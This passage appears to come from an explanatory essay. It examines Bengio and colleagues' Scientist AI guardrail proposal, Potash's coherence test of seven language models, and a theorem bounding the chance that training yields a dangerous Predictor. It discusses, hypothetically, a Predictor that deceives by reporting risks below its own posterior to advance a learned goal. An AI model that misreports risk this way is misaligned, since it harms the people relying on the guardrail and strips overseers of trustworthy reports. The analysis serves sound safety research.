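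In the talk, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold what it knows, but people could trust it when it was confident. If the premises hold, this conclusion is reasonable for deducible statements in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. For future harms, people could trust the system only to report the posterior accurately. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" can be correct even if the posterior is badly wrong about the additive.

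Bengio and colleagues concede that the posterior "can be mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior," and that their theorems do not settle whether it identifies the relevant dangers. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) similarly notes that, for Bayesian methods in general, even a well-computed posterior does not by itself justify a causal claim.

### How consistent current models are

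The Predictor could estimate the probability of X directly, or by considering each possible value *z* of a latent variable and adding up the results:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

A system is *coherent* if the two answers agree, and the Scientist AI's training would penalise disagreement. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven current language models are coherent without such training.

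In one test question, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from track records whether one source is careful. The correct probability that this source is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the source is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is not, so the overall chance of closing is 30.7%. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

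The table gives Potash's results in log-odds. Near a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent gap is an estimate of the incoherence left after correcting for the effects of rewording a question. The last column covers only answers with a gap of 0.1 or less.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
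| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The two most coherent models differed from their own calculations by less than two percentage points on average. Potash found clear evidence of a persistent gap in GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though GPT's was small. Averaging repeated answers would not remove such a gap. Longer reasoning did not make answers more coherent. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 57 questions, some of which tested more than one latent variable.

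Most models were also consistent on questions about interventions. But DeepSeek and GLM each made one large error, giving the rate observed among cases that happened to receive a treatment instead of the rate if everyone received it. Both models answered the component questions correctly, and combining those answers would have given the right result.

In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), so checking coherence is a useful way to find unreliable answers when nobody knows the truth. But even the coherent answers were off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error arose because the models had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers in some questions.

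A coherent system can also be wrong about what its latent variable represents. Potash's questions about sources supply the model with the assumption that each report is right or wrong independently of the others, given how careful its source is. A model that made the same assumption about the ten reports on the additive could reach 99.4% and still be perfectly coherent. The two tumour models are also both coherent, but at most one describes the tumours correctly.

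### Honest error and deception

A Predictor could underestimate a danger because its posterior is wrong, or because training has given it a goal that it can advance by misleading people. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the prior, the model class and the data, and not on the answer's effects. A Predictor that faithfully reports a mistaken posterior is therefore making an honest error. To deceive, it would have to give an answer that differs from the posterior.

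The paper's safety argument is about deception and other coordinated departures from the posterior. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, or very large ones. They argue that few randomly initialised networks would make such errors, and that training gives no reward for them. Their theorem states that

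$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R.$$

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and *C* limits how much training can multiply that share. The paper argues that both are small but does not measure either. To show how small *R* might be, it gives the example of a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper stresses that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

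Mistakes with a common cause are not independent. If the Predictor is wrong about the latent variable for the additive's safety, it may underestimate the danger of thousands of foods, even though it has no goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare and to conflict with other evidence.

However, if the posterior itself is wrong about the additive, the Predictor does not count as dangerous under the theorem, because the theorem's measure of harm uses the posterior's own probabilities. The paper also needs the assumption that decisions based on the exact posterior would keep the risk within the limit.

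Training that ignores the effects of answers is a reasonable defence against learned deception, and it could work even if the posterior is sometimes mistaken. But correcting an honest error about the additive would require better evidence, such as a toxicity test. If the test showed that the additive was poisonous, engineers could add this result to their questions and see how the Predictor's answers changed. An honest Predictor should raise its estimates of harm for every food that contains the additive. If some estimates stayed low without a good explanation, the engineers would have reason to suspect another error or deception.
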